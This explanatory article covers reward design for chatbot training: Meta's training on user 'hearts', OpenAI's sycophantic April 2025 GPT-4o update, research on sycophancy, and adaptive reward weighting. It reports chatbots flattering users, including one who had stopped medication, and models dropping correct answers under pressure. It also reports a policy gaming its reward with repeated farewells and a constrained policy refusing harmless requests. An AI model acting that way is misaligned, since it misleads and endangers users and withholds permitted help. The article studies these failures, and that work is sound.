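In live A/B tests with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The smaller figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person may send dozens, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The 28% rise is much more certain. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

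Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because only the differences between the scores matter. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, so by the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's answer about 52% of the time. The losses are small for an average answer, though they could be larger for particular kinds of request.

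Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points at a weight of 0.1 and did not rise further at 0.3. If that increase is real, reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 would have restored some helpfulness without reducing violations.

The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by 2% or less. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said goodbye more often. The aggressive version overused closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and, when one user typed gibberish, said goodbye turn after turn. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

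### Why a good forecast made a poor target

P[Love] still predicted hearts. Its average score rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, and real hearts also rose more in the aggressive version, though by somewhat less than the score in each. But hearts became a weaker sign of a good conversation, a relationship that the comparison of ten earlier versions had never tested.

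A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a chatbot's score equals users' satisfaction plus a bonus for saying goodbye. Ten versions of the chatbot range from 50 to 60 points in satisfaction, but all say goodbye at about the same rate. The bonus then adds about the same amount to every score, so the scores track satisfaction almost perfectly and comparing the ten versions can't reveal the bonus.

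A policy trained on the score can gain five points by satisfying users more, which requires better answers to thousands of kinds of question, or by earning the bonus, which only requires ending more messages with a farewell. Training quickly reinforces the easier change, so the score rises without any improvement in satisfaction. In ordinary use, a warm goodbye is often a sign that a conversation went well, but adding one to a bad conversation does not make it good. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this failure causal Goodhart.

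P[Love] can therefore be a sound release check for models trained on other things but a poor one for models trained on P[Love] itself, which need to be judged by some other measure. Han and colleagues found the farewells by reading conversations, and limited the problem by trying several weights and favouring the moderate one.

They also suggest counting P[Love] only when an answer's helpfulness score is high, but leave this for future work. In a weighted sum, enough hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness. With a minimum helpfulness score, hearts can't make up for helpfulness below that minimum. If the minimum were 0.75 in the invented example, the flattering answer, which scores 0.7, would get no reward for its likely hearts.

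### The GPT-4o update, day by day

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process in which developers test many small adjustments separately, combine the promising ones and train a new version with reward signals from several sources. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on intended behaviour), and whether users like them. The Model Spec includes an instruction not to be sycophantic, meaning not to flatter users or agree with them just to please them.

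OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers that ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day, according to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) in the *Wall Street Journal*. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept relying on the method for later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

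The April 2025 update combined several changes, including fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It also changed how training used feedback from users, partly by adding a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April, and users posted examples of its flattery over the weekend. Fortune described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious reports. One user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Such screenshots don't establish how common the behaviour was, but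 OpenAI acknowledged that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. OpenAI said the new prompt reduced much of the harm. Changing a prompt is quick because it doesn't alter the model's parameters, but it therefore leaves the sycophancy learned in training in place. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that prompting can't simply switch off sycophancy once training has built it into a model (The Decoder, 2025). The old prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects".

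On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. It took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to The Decoder, free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, expected paying users to have it later that day. VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on Tuesday night. In it, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison, who collected the company's explanations as they appeared (Willison, 2025), called it a "relatively thin post". OpenAI published its longer account on Friday 2 May.

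### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, which included mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but the people this update put at risk were often the users themselves.

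The A/B tests, which compared versions on thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, also favoured the update. But the update had trained the model to earn better thumbs votes, so good votes mostly confirmed that the training had worked and were weak evidence that the answers had improved. Similarly, in Meta's experiment, an A/B test that counted only hearts would have selected the aggressive version despite its repeated goodbyes.

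A short A/B test can also miss effects that build up over weeks, and its averages can hide rare but serious harm. If an update pleased most people a little but encouraged one user in 10,000 to do something dangerous, average approval would rise while 50,000 of 500 million weekly users were put in danger.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release. Some of them reported that the GPT-4o update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable votes and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

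One case is not enough to show how much weight testers' doubts deserve. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, including those that turn out well, their unease is weak evidence of a problem, and OpenAI's account gives no figures on how often that happens. But people who talk freely with a model can notice a problem that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI could at least have paused the release to find out what was bothering the testers.

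After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. *Quoting Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) gives an example of a sycophancy measure. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to judge, among other things, whether its model Claude was willing to push back and whether it maintained its positions when challenged.

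### What OpenAI's explanation leaves open

OpenAI believes the changes, taken together, "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy. Georgetown Law describes this as giving more weight to user satisfaction. OpenAI did not say that it had raised any existing weight, and the weakening could have happened without that. As the shares in Meta's experiment show, adding a new term reduces the influence of the old ones even if their weights stay the same.

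The company also said that each change had looked beneficial individually. The invented pair of answers shows how such changes can cause a problem together. Without hearts, the honest answer leads by 0.10. If three unrelated changes each shift the difference by 0.04 in favour of the flattering answer, any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.06, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02.

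Training can magnify this reversal. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference model and the KL penalty strength is β = 0.05, training on the original objective gives the flattering answer a probability of 12%. Any one of the changes raises this to 23%, an increase of 11 percentage points. Adding three such increases would give about 46%, but all three changes together raise the probability to 60%. A team could therefore measure each change accurately and still underestimate their combined effect unless it also tests them together.

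In its two explanations, OpenAI did not give the weight on the thumbs signal or any other term, identify the primary reward signal, or say how much each change contributed. It called its diagnosis an "early assessment". Meta compared otherwise identical models with and without the hearts term, but OpenAI published no such comparison for its new term. The thumbs votes are a plausible cause, and OpenAI thought they probably amplified the problem, but outsiders cannot separate their effect from that of memory, fresher data or the system prompt. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

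The two explanations also differ on what was new. On 29 April, OpenAI said it normally used thumbs votes to shape its models. On 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had used the votes differently for earlier versions, such as to select training examples. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback, but this doesn't settle what was new about the update.

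Georgetown Law also asks who approved the release, how the update had scored on internal tests and exactly what OpenAI changed afterwards. By late July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes. It promised in its first statement to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and most of its later commitments concerned testing and communication. None of these commitments ruled out training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

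### Are users better judges than annotators?

There is a good case for using users' reactions. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements may not reflect what ordinary users care about. For example, an annotator can judge whether instructions for fixing a printer look clear, but only the user knows whether they worked. Reactions also arrive in large numbers and concern real requests. Those collected from the current version are on-policy data that needs no extra labelling. OpenAI similarly noted that a thumbs-down vote usually means something went wrong.

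The main objection is that users reward agreement. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in *Science* of chatbots' advice about personal relationships. The 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions were harmful or illegal. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, those who talked to an agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred it to a less agreeable one. A reward based on their votes would therefore be higher for the agreeable chatbot, which had already influenced the views of the people voting.

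Replacing users with annotators doesn't remove the bias. In a 2023 Anthropic study using 266 common misconceptions, cited by Georgetown Law, reward models trained on human preferences often scored a convincing answer that confirmed the misconception higher than a more accurate one. An annotator who doesn't know the right answer can mistake confidence and agreement for quality, just as a user can.

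*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines where sycophancy comes from, using 13 saved versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to released chatbots. All the base models already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and they ranked sources in the same order as the chatbots later trained from them. However, dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every version that had gone through further training. This behaviour therefore seems to come from the way developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, and removing thumbs votes from the objective probably wouldn't eliminate it.

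It may make more sense to trust votes more for some kinds of request than for others. A thumbs-down on code that doesn't run is evidence of a fault, but a thumbs-up on advice about a quarrel may only mean that the advice took the user's side. In Meta's experiment, hearts clustered in emotional conversations, and the gains from training on them were largest there too. Using the same weight for all requests therefore gave hearts the most influence where approval was least reliable as a sign of quality. Hostile users can also bias such votes by deliberately rewarding bad answers.

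Developers also have commercial reasons to keep using this feedback. In December 2025, Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT in response to competition from Google, and the plan included "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Fortune (2026) reports that a small group of users begged Altman to keep GPT-4o available, and that OpenAI considered feedback about its warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those models let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the warmth. These settings let people ask for warmth without training everyone's model to seek approval, although a friendlier style could still make a model more agreeable.

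### Sycophancy in 2026

Some forms of sycophancy have become much rarer. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Twenty-two of the 50 had expired, including six of the eleven on sycophancy and deception. One of the expired findings was that models abandon correct answers when challenged. Only three findings had strengthened, but one of them was that models adjust their praise to match a user's preference.

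Other research suggests that models still abandon answers when users object. Queen and Zou note that an effect can disappear from the overall trend but remain strong in individual models. *Locating Sycophancy* found that when a user's objection names an alternative answer, most of the fully trained open models give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

Models also have more trouble holding a correct position in longer conversations. *SPINE* (2026) counts a collapse only if a model first states the correct position and later abandons it under repeated pressure. In every model, the share of collapses grew as conversations went on. The count is cumulative, so it could not fall, but its growth shows that some models that withstood early pressure gave way later. Among commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed least often. Models resisted unethical requests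 better than questions built on false assumptions. A gradual weakening of a model's position did not reliably predict a collapse, so developers can't rely on it as a warning.

Sycophancy is harder to measure when a question has no correct answer. Rajtmajer (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models the same Reddit posts in two forms, once as an account of someone else and once as the user's own. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism when the post was presented as the user's own. The gap was largest when the user seemed lonely or distressed, and the models often became evasive rather than openly agreeing. A model could therefore stick to the right answers in an arithmetic test and still withhold criticism that a distressed person needs to hear.

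## Weights that adjust themselves toward targets people set

In Meta's experiment with hearts, safety violations rose while the safety weight stayed at 0.3. To correct this, the team would have had to notice the rise, pick a larger weight and train again, much as Facebook's staff revised the weight of a reaction by hand. People can instead set a target, such as a violation rate of at most 5%, and let an algorithm adjust the objective weights during training until the policy meets it. They then don't have to guess what behaviour a given weight will produce. But they still have to choose how much the algorithm changes the weights when the policy misses the target, and a poor choice can make the weights swing or follow noise.

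### A price on violations

The classic method uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Training maximises

reward − λ × cost

where the cost measures something people want to limit and λ, the multiplier, is its objective weight. After each round, the algorithm measures how often the policy breaks the rules and updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (violation rate − limit))

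The weight λ rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, and the step size η sets how strongly it reacts. Taking the maximum with zero stops λ from turning negative, because a negative weight would reward violations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint.

Suppose the limit is 5%, η is 10, λ starts at 0.5, and four successive rounds have violation rates of 9%, 7%, 5% and 3%.

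| Violation rate | Gap to the limit | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | +4 points | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| 7% | +2 points | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 3% | −2 points | −0.2 | 0.9 |

The weight peaks just as violations fall to the limit. The policy needs no further correction at that point, but the penalty is more than twice as strong as at the start, so training keeps reducing violations until they reach 3%. A chatbot in this state may be refusing harmless requests to keep violations lower than the limit requires. The weight then takes several rounds to fall enough to ease the pressure on the policy, and by then violations may be heading back above the limit.

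This happens because λ is a running total of past gaps, so it keeps growing as long as any gap remains, even if the gap is closing quickly. Engineers call this integral control. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained simulated robots this way and saw the cost and the multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. This pattern is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They built on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which found that the method's equations describe an oscillator.

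Reducing η slows the swings but lets the policy break the limit for longer. Convergence proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many versions of the policy may therefore violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Freezing the multiplier λ at a good value doesn't solve the problem either, because the policy's incentive to violate the limit changes as it finds new ways to earn reward.

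### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues add a term that responds to the direction in which violations are moving. In the notation above, the rule becomes

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (violation rate − limit) + κ × (violation rate − previous violation rate))

While violations fall, the added term is negative and keeps the weight lower than it would otherwise be. With κ = 10, the same four rates, and no change in the violation rate before the first round, λ goes to 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and then 0.3, so it is already falling when violations reach the limit.

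In real training the violation rates would also respond to λ. Suppose that in each round the rate falls by 0.4 points for every 0.1 by which λ exceeds 0.5, and rises by the same amount when λ is below 0.5. Starting again from 9%, the two rules give these violation rates:

| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 9.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| With damping | 9.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 5.3% |

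Under the basic rule, violations almost disappear and then climb most of the way back. With damping, they stay within half a point of the limit from the sixth round on.

Control engineers call the added term proportional because its contribution over many rounds is proportional to the current gap. The full controller also has a derivative term, which adjusts for where violations are heading, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, their controller reduced the oscillations and achieved the best results published at the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes oscillation as a serious issue with these methods and mentions newer controllers that researchers are trying.

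Measurement noise also moves the weight. If a policy's true violation rate is 5% and the team checks 200 outputs per round, the measured rate will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. With η = 10, λ then moves by about 0.15 per round from noise alone. Checking 2,000 outputs cuts this to about 0.05. Averaging over several rounds also helps, but the average lags behind the policy, which makes overshoot worse.

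### Limits on harm in chatbot training

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the multiplier to language models, an approach known as constrained RLHF. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One network learns from the helpfulness judgements and supplies the reward, and another learns from the harmlessness judgements and supplies the cost. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, and λ changes with the measured cost.

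The experiment compared this moving weight with seven fixed ones: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the model less than the moving weight did. The experiment did not test whether some other fixed weight, such as 3, would have done as well. In simple problems, a fixed weight equal to λ's final value leads to the same solution. The multiplier's advantage is that it finds this value in one run instead of seven.

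The limit applies only to the average of the cost model's scores. A policy can satisfy it by giving harmful answers that the cost model scores too low. It can also satisfy a limit of zero with nine answers that each cost −1 and a tenth that costs 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

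*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version of Safe RLHF for models that handle images as well as text, includes two stabilisers. It uses a moving average of the cost model's scores, which reduces the influence of any one noisy batch. It also divides the training loss by 1 + λ, so the weights on reward and cost always add up to one. When λ is 0.5, reward gets 67% of the weight and cost gets 33%. When λ is 9, reward gets 10% and cost gets 90%. A rising λ therefore shifts weight from reward to cost without also making every update to the policy larger.

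### Trade-offs that fixed weights miss

A multiplier needs a limit that someone can state, such as 5% violations. For goals like accuracy and brevity, people may only know that they want a good balance. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that fixed weights can miss such a balance entirely. Suppose training could produce three policies:

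| Policy | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 |

None of them beats another on both goals, so all three lie on the *Pareto front*. With equal weights, A and C each total 0.50 and B totals 0.45. More weight on accuracy favours A and more weight on brevity favours C, so no choice of weights puts B first. A weighted sum can reach only the parts of the front that bulge outward, and B lies where the front curves inward.

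How much this matters depends on the use. A policy that behaved like A half the time and like C the other half would average 0.50 on both goals and beat B, but someone who needs each answer to be reasonably accurate and reasonably short would still prefer B. Changing the weights during training only changes the path of training. The policy may then end up between A and C instead of at one of them, but B still isn't the top scorer.

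Lu and colleagues also have a more practical reason for adjusting the weights. Some goals are easier to learn than others, and with fixed weights, training effort keeps going to goals that have stopped improving.

They propose two methods. In the simpler one, people choose the weights and the algorithm leaves them alone, but it multiplies the total reward by a factor that depends on whether the latest version of the policy extends the front. With two goals, extending the front means adding to the area that lies below and to the left of at least one saved version. If one version scores 0.8 and 0.5, it covers an area of 0.40. A new version at 0.7 and 0.7 adds 0.14. The factor is

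0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added area)

so it is 0.71 in this case and would be 0.5 if the new version had added nothing.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They tested the method with three training algorithms and three sets of weights, and it improved all three averages in four of the nine comparisons. For example, when the weights favoured accuracy, the method raised accuracy with the REINFORCE algorithm from 78.9% to 80.5% and made answers slightly shorter and clearer. With equal weights, accuracy fell slightly with both REINFORCE and GRPO, another of the algorithms. Lu and colleagues think the multiplier was often too high with equal weights, which made the updates too aggressive.

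GRPO normally divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which cancels any factor applied to the whole group. Unless the experiments used a version without that division, the multiplier had no effect and the differences in the GRPO results came from chance.

The more elaborate method estimates how much each goal's learning contributes to overall improvement and shifts weight toward the goals that contribute most. On the same model and mathematics problems, it produced better trade-offs than fixed weights in all three settings. Lu and colleagues intend it for cases where nobody has stated a preference between the goals. Its main risk is that, without such a preference, it may shift weight toward a goal that is easy to improve but matters little to anyone.

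### JudgePanel: targets, caps and pauses

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit targets. It trains a 14-billion-parameter model to compare two answers by writing a discussion among several imagined evaluators and then giving a verdict. Its four reward terms cover whether the verdict is right, whether the discussion is genuine, whether it was worth having, and whether the text follows the required format. The model mastered the format within about 50 training steps but kept learning the other three throughout.

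Each term has a target for its average reward, such as 0.95 for verdicts and 0.99 for format. Every five steps, the algorithm compares each average with its target and adjusts the term's weight in proportion to the gap. For the same gap, a weight rises five times as much when its term is below target as it falls when the term is above target. The algorithm then clips the result to a permitted range, 3 to 10 for verdicts and 1 to 4 for the other terms, and sets the new weight to 70% of the clipped value plus 30% of the old weight.

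If verdicts average 0.60, they are 0.35 below their target. The verdict weight starts at 5, so the rule first computes 5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 5.88, then averages this with the old weight to get 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5.88 = 5.61. A format score of 1.00 is 0.01 above its target, which lowers the format weight only from 2 to 1.9986. The rule therefore shifts influence toward harder terms mostly by raising their weights, not by lowering the weights of mastered terms.

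The choice of targets matters because even a small, harmless gap keeps raising a weight. If the format score settled at 0.97, just below its target, its weight would grow by 0.7% at each update and double in about 100 updates. Like λ, these weights accumulate past gaps and can overshoot. The cap stops the growth at 4, and the five-step pause gives the policy time to respond before the next change. Unless a weight hits a bound, averaging only makes each step 30% smaller and does not smooth the noise in the measured rewards.

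| Test | Algorithm | Fixed weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | GRPO | 87.45% | 89.98% |
| RewardBench | GDPO | 89.74% | 91.33% |
| RM-Bench | GRPO | 83.98% | 85.64% |
| RM-Bench | GDPO | 84.98% | 87.54% |

The table gives accuracy on two tests of judges. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that rescales each reward term separately before summing them, so that a term with widely varying scores doesn't dominate the total. Adaptive weights did better in all four comparisons, by 1.6 to 2.6 points. Qian and colleagues report no error bars, and in another of their comparisons the gains for GDPO are 1.7 and 2.3 points instead of 1.6 and 2.6. They also didn't test the caps, pauses and averaging separately, so the results support the combination but not any one stabiliser.

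Changing a reward's weight can't produce a training signal when every output in a group gets the same reward. Suppose a policy writes four answers to one problem, and two are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, so GRPO gives the answers training signals of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four are wrong, the signals are all 0, and multiplying the reward by 10 doesn't change them. But the average reward is then as far below its target as possible, so a rule like JudgePanel's will keep raising the weight until it reaches the cap.

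The remedy has to make the rewards differ between answers. JudgePanel gives partial credit when a verdict is wrong, for example 0.5 if most of the imagined evaluators were right at the start and 0.3 if only a minority were. Four wrong verdicts can then earn different rewards, and training can continue. Easier problems would also help. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey of training operations that a run can continue without reliably improving the model, so developers need to track how many groups of answers still produce a training signal.

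### A tutor that changes its priorities

In *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, Yuh and Jain (2026) adjusted weights separately for each of 40 people learning to land a simulated drone. Before each attempt, the tutoring system chose whether to help with the controls and whether to give positive, neutral or negative feedback. Its three goals were to match learners' confidence to their performance, match their workload to their performance, and improve their skill.

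The three weights add up to 1 and start out equal. After every ten attempts, the algorithm calculates how far the learner is from each goal and gives more weight to the goals that are furthest off. A KL penalty pulls the weights toward a *prior*, a set of weights chosen in advance. The same kind of penalty keeps a chatbot close to its reference model.

The prior is meant to keep ten bad attempts from overturning the tutor's priorities, but Yuh and Jain set the penalty for departing from it at a strength of only 0.01 because they wanted the weights to adapt quickly. Suppose a learner's confidence is 10 points from its goal and their workload is 5 points from its goal. The formula squares each distance, multiplies the result by 0.25 and uses that as an exponent, so the confidence goal should get more than 100 million times the weight of the workload goal. With equal weights as the prior, the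 penalty reduces this ratio by less than a fifth. If the calculation were run to completion, it would put almost all the weight on one goal, and only the wait of ten attempts between updates would do much to slow the change.

The main priority changed during training for 16 of the 40 learners. It was confidence throughout for nine, workload for eight and skill for seven. The workload group finished with the highest average score, 934 out of 1,000, and the skill group with the lowest, 652. The algorithm emphasises skill when a learner performs badly, so low scores may have caused the emphasis on skill rather than resulted from it, and the comparison doesn't show that emphasising workload teaches people better.

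The experiment had no group with fixed weights, so Yuh and Jain acknowledge that they can't tell whether learners whose weights changed did better than they would have with a static tutor. They still take the lack of significant differences between most groups as a sign that everyone benefited, but the groups would also look alike if the changes had made no difference to anyone. The study does show that a tutor can recompute its priorities while someone is learning.

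### When a model picks the weights for each answer

JudgePanel and the tutor apply the same weights to everything the policy does until the next update. Some systems set new weights for each output, so noise can change the outputs' ranking. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in group travel planning, where one itinerary has to suit several people. A language model judge scored each traveller's satisfaction and set each traveller's weight.

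The researchers took 60 plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people and made 55 rewrites of each. The rewrites changed the order, wording or layout but kept the itinerary and the facts about who would be satisfied, so a consistent judge would give every version of a plan the same score. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, always gave identical scores to identical text in these tests, so any variation in its scores for a plan came from the rewriting.

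For groups of eight, changes in the weights moved a plan's score by 14% of the scores' standard deviation on average. In the worst case, the shifts covered a range of 81%. For groups of two, the figures were 2.6% and 18%. In one plan for five people, the judge's weights differed from their usual values as follows:

| Traveller | Satisfaction (1–10) | Usual weight | Weight this time | Effect on score |
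|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.126 | 0.100 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.139 | 0.100 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.228 | 0.300 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.251 | 0.300 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.255 | 0.200 | −0.33 |

The plan lost 0.69 points because the judge moved weight from satisfied travellers to dissatisfied ones. If everyone had been equally satisfied, the same changes would have cancelled out. Noise in the weights therefore distorts the score most when people disagree, which is also when the choice of weights matters most. In GRPO, a shift of this size can determine whether training reinforces an answer or discourages it.

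The weights were still a minor source of noise, accounting for only 2% to 7% of the variation in scores. Most of the rest came from the judge's estimates of satisfaction. But the noise from the weights is easy to remove. Zheng and colleagues set the weights once per request, before the judge sees any plan, and give more weight to travellers with demanding requirements. With the judge's own weights, the variance of the scores was 1.58 times as large for groups of eight as for groups of two, compared with 1.18 times when the weights were set in advance.

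They then trained a model on the more stable scores. It reached 7.07 on a measure of how well plans served the group, compared with 6.50 for a model trained on a judge's overall scores and 6.17 before this training. Fairness rose from 48.1 to 49.8, while training on the overall scores lowered it to 46.4. The new method also estimated satisfaction differently, with separate assessments for each traveller and automatic fact checks, so the gains can't be attributed to the fixed weights alone.

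### Switching from one reward to another

A *reward switch* replaces one reward with another partway through training. It helps when the reward people ultimately care about is too rare for a policy to earn early in training. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, trained a simulated robot arm on a cabinet task. One reward gave frequent credit for rough progress, and another was faithful to the task itself. Their method, RHyVE, tests candidate rewards by copying the partly trained policy, training each copy briefly on a different reward and comparing the results.

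These comparisons were unreliable early in training. At the first checkpoint, the reward that came out best often changed when the test was repeated, and the differences were close to zero. Results were clearer at later checkpoints if the copies trained for long enough. A weak policy may not get far enough in the task for the choice of reward to matter.

The table shows average success over eight runs, at the best point of training and at the end.

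| Method | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Planned switch after 50 epochs | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Planned switch after 100 epochs | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The extra training in the second row uses as much computation as RHyVE's tests. It closed most of the gap in peak success but did not improve success at the end. The runs also varied widely. The switch after 50 epochs had the higher peak in only five of eight paired runs, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time (p = 0.305). In another set of eight runs, an abrupt switch at epoch 50 gave an average peak of only 0.185, though success at the end was still 0.120. The evidence that switching helps the policy keep what it has learned is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises the peak.

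Wu and colleagues also tried three algorithms that decided during training whether to switch, based on the latest comparisons. Their average peaks were between 0.05 and 0.11, below the 0.215 reached with the task reward and no switch. Some runs never switched, while others switched too late or to the wrong reward. For this task, switching at a time fixed in advance worked better than reacting to noisy evidence, but no single time suited every case. With one set of rewards written by a language model, switching after 50 epochs raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639. With another, it raised the peak only from 0.145 to 0.207, and not switching did better in trial runs.

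Wu and colleagues define a test for collapse to separate lasting success from a brief spike. A run has collapsed if its best checkpoint reached a set level of success and the average of its last five evaluations is below a much lower level. With thresholds of 0.20 and 0.05, for example, a run that peaks at 0.60 and averages 0.03 over its last five evaluations has collapsed, while one that never exceeds 0.10 has not. The test therefore needs to be used alongside a measure of success. On a cube-stacking task, no run counted as collapsed, because none had succeeded often enough to meet the first condition.

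## Retraining the reward model in rounds: what controlled experiments found

Iterated RLHF retrains the reward model in every round rather than changing its weight in the objective. Changing the weight can't repair a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong outputs. If the reward model overrates apologies, raising its weight produces more of them, and lowering its weight also reduces the effect of its correct scores. Researchers have compared iterated RLHF with training a reward model once, and have tested what to carry over from one round to the next.

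### From one round to many

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the usual scores. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained against it, and new clips came from the policy as it improved. To test whether feedback had to continue throughout training, the researchers also ran a version that gathered all its comparisons at the start. In this test, a program always chose the clip with the higher true score, so inconsistent judges can't explain the result.

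The version trained only on early comparisons performed poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same volleys repeated endlessly. The early clips came from an untrained player, so they probably showed many lost points and few scored ones. Once the policy could return the ball, it reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on.

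Anthropic later trained a chatbot in rounds. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company's reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had few examples to learn from. The team used its best policy to collect new comparisons, mixed them with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the process. RLHF tends to narrow the range of a policy's outputs, so the team collected comparisons from several saved versions of the policy at once.

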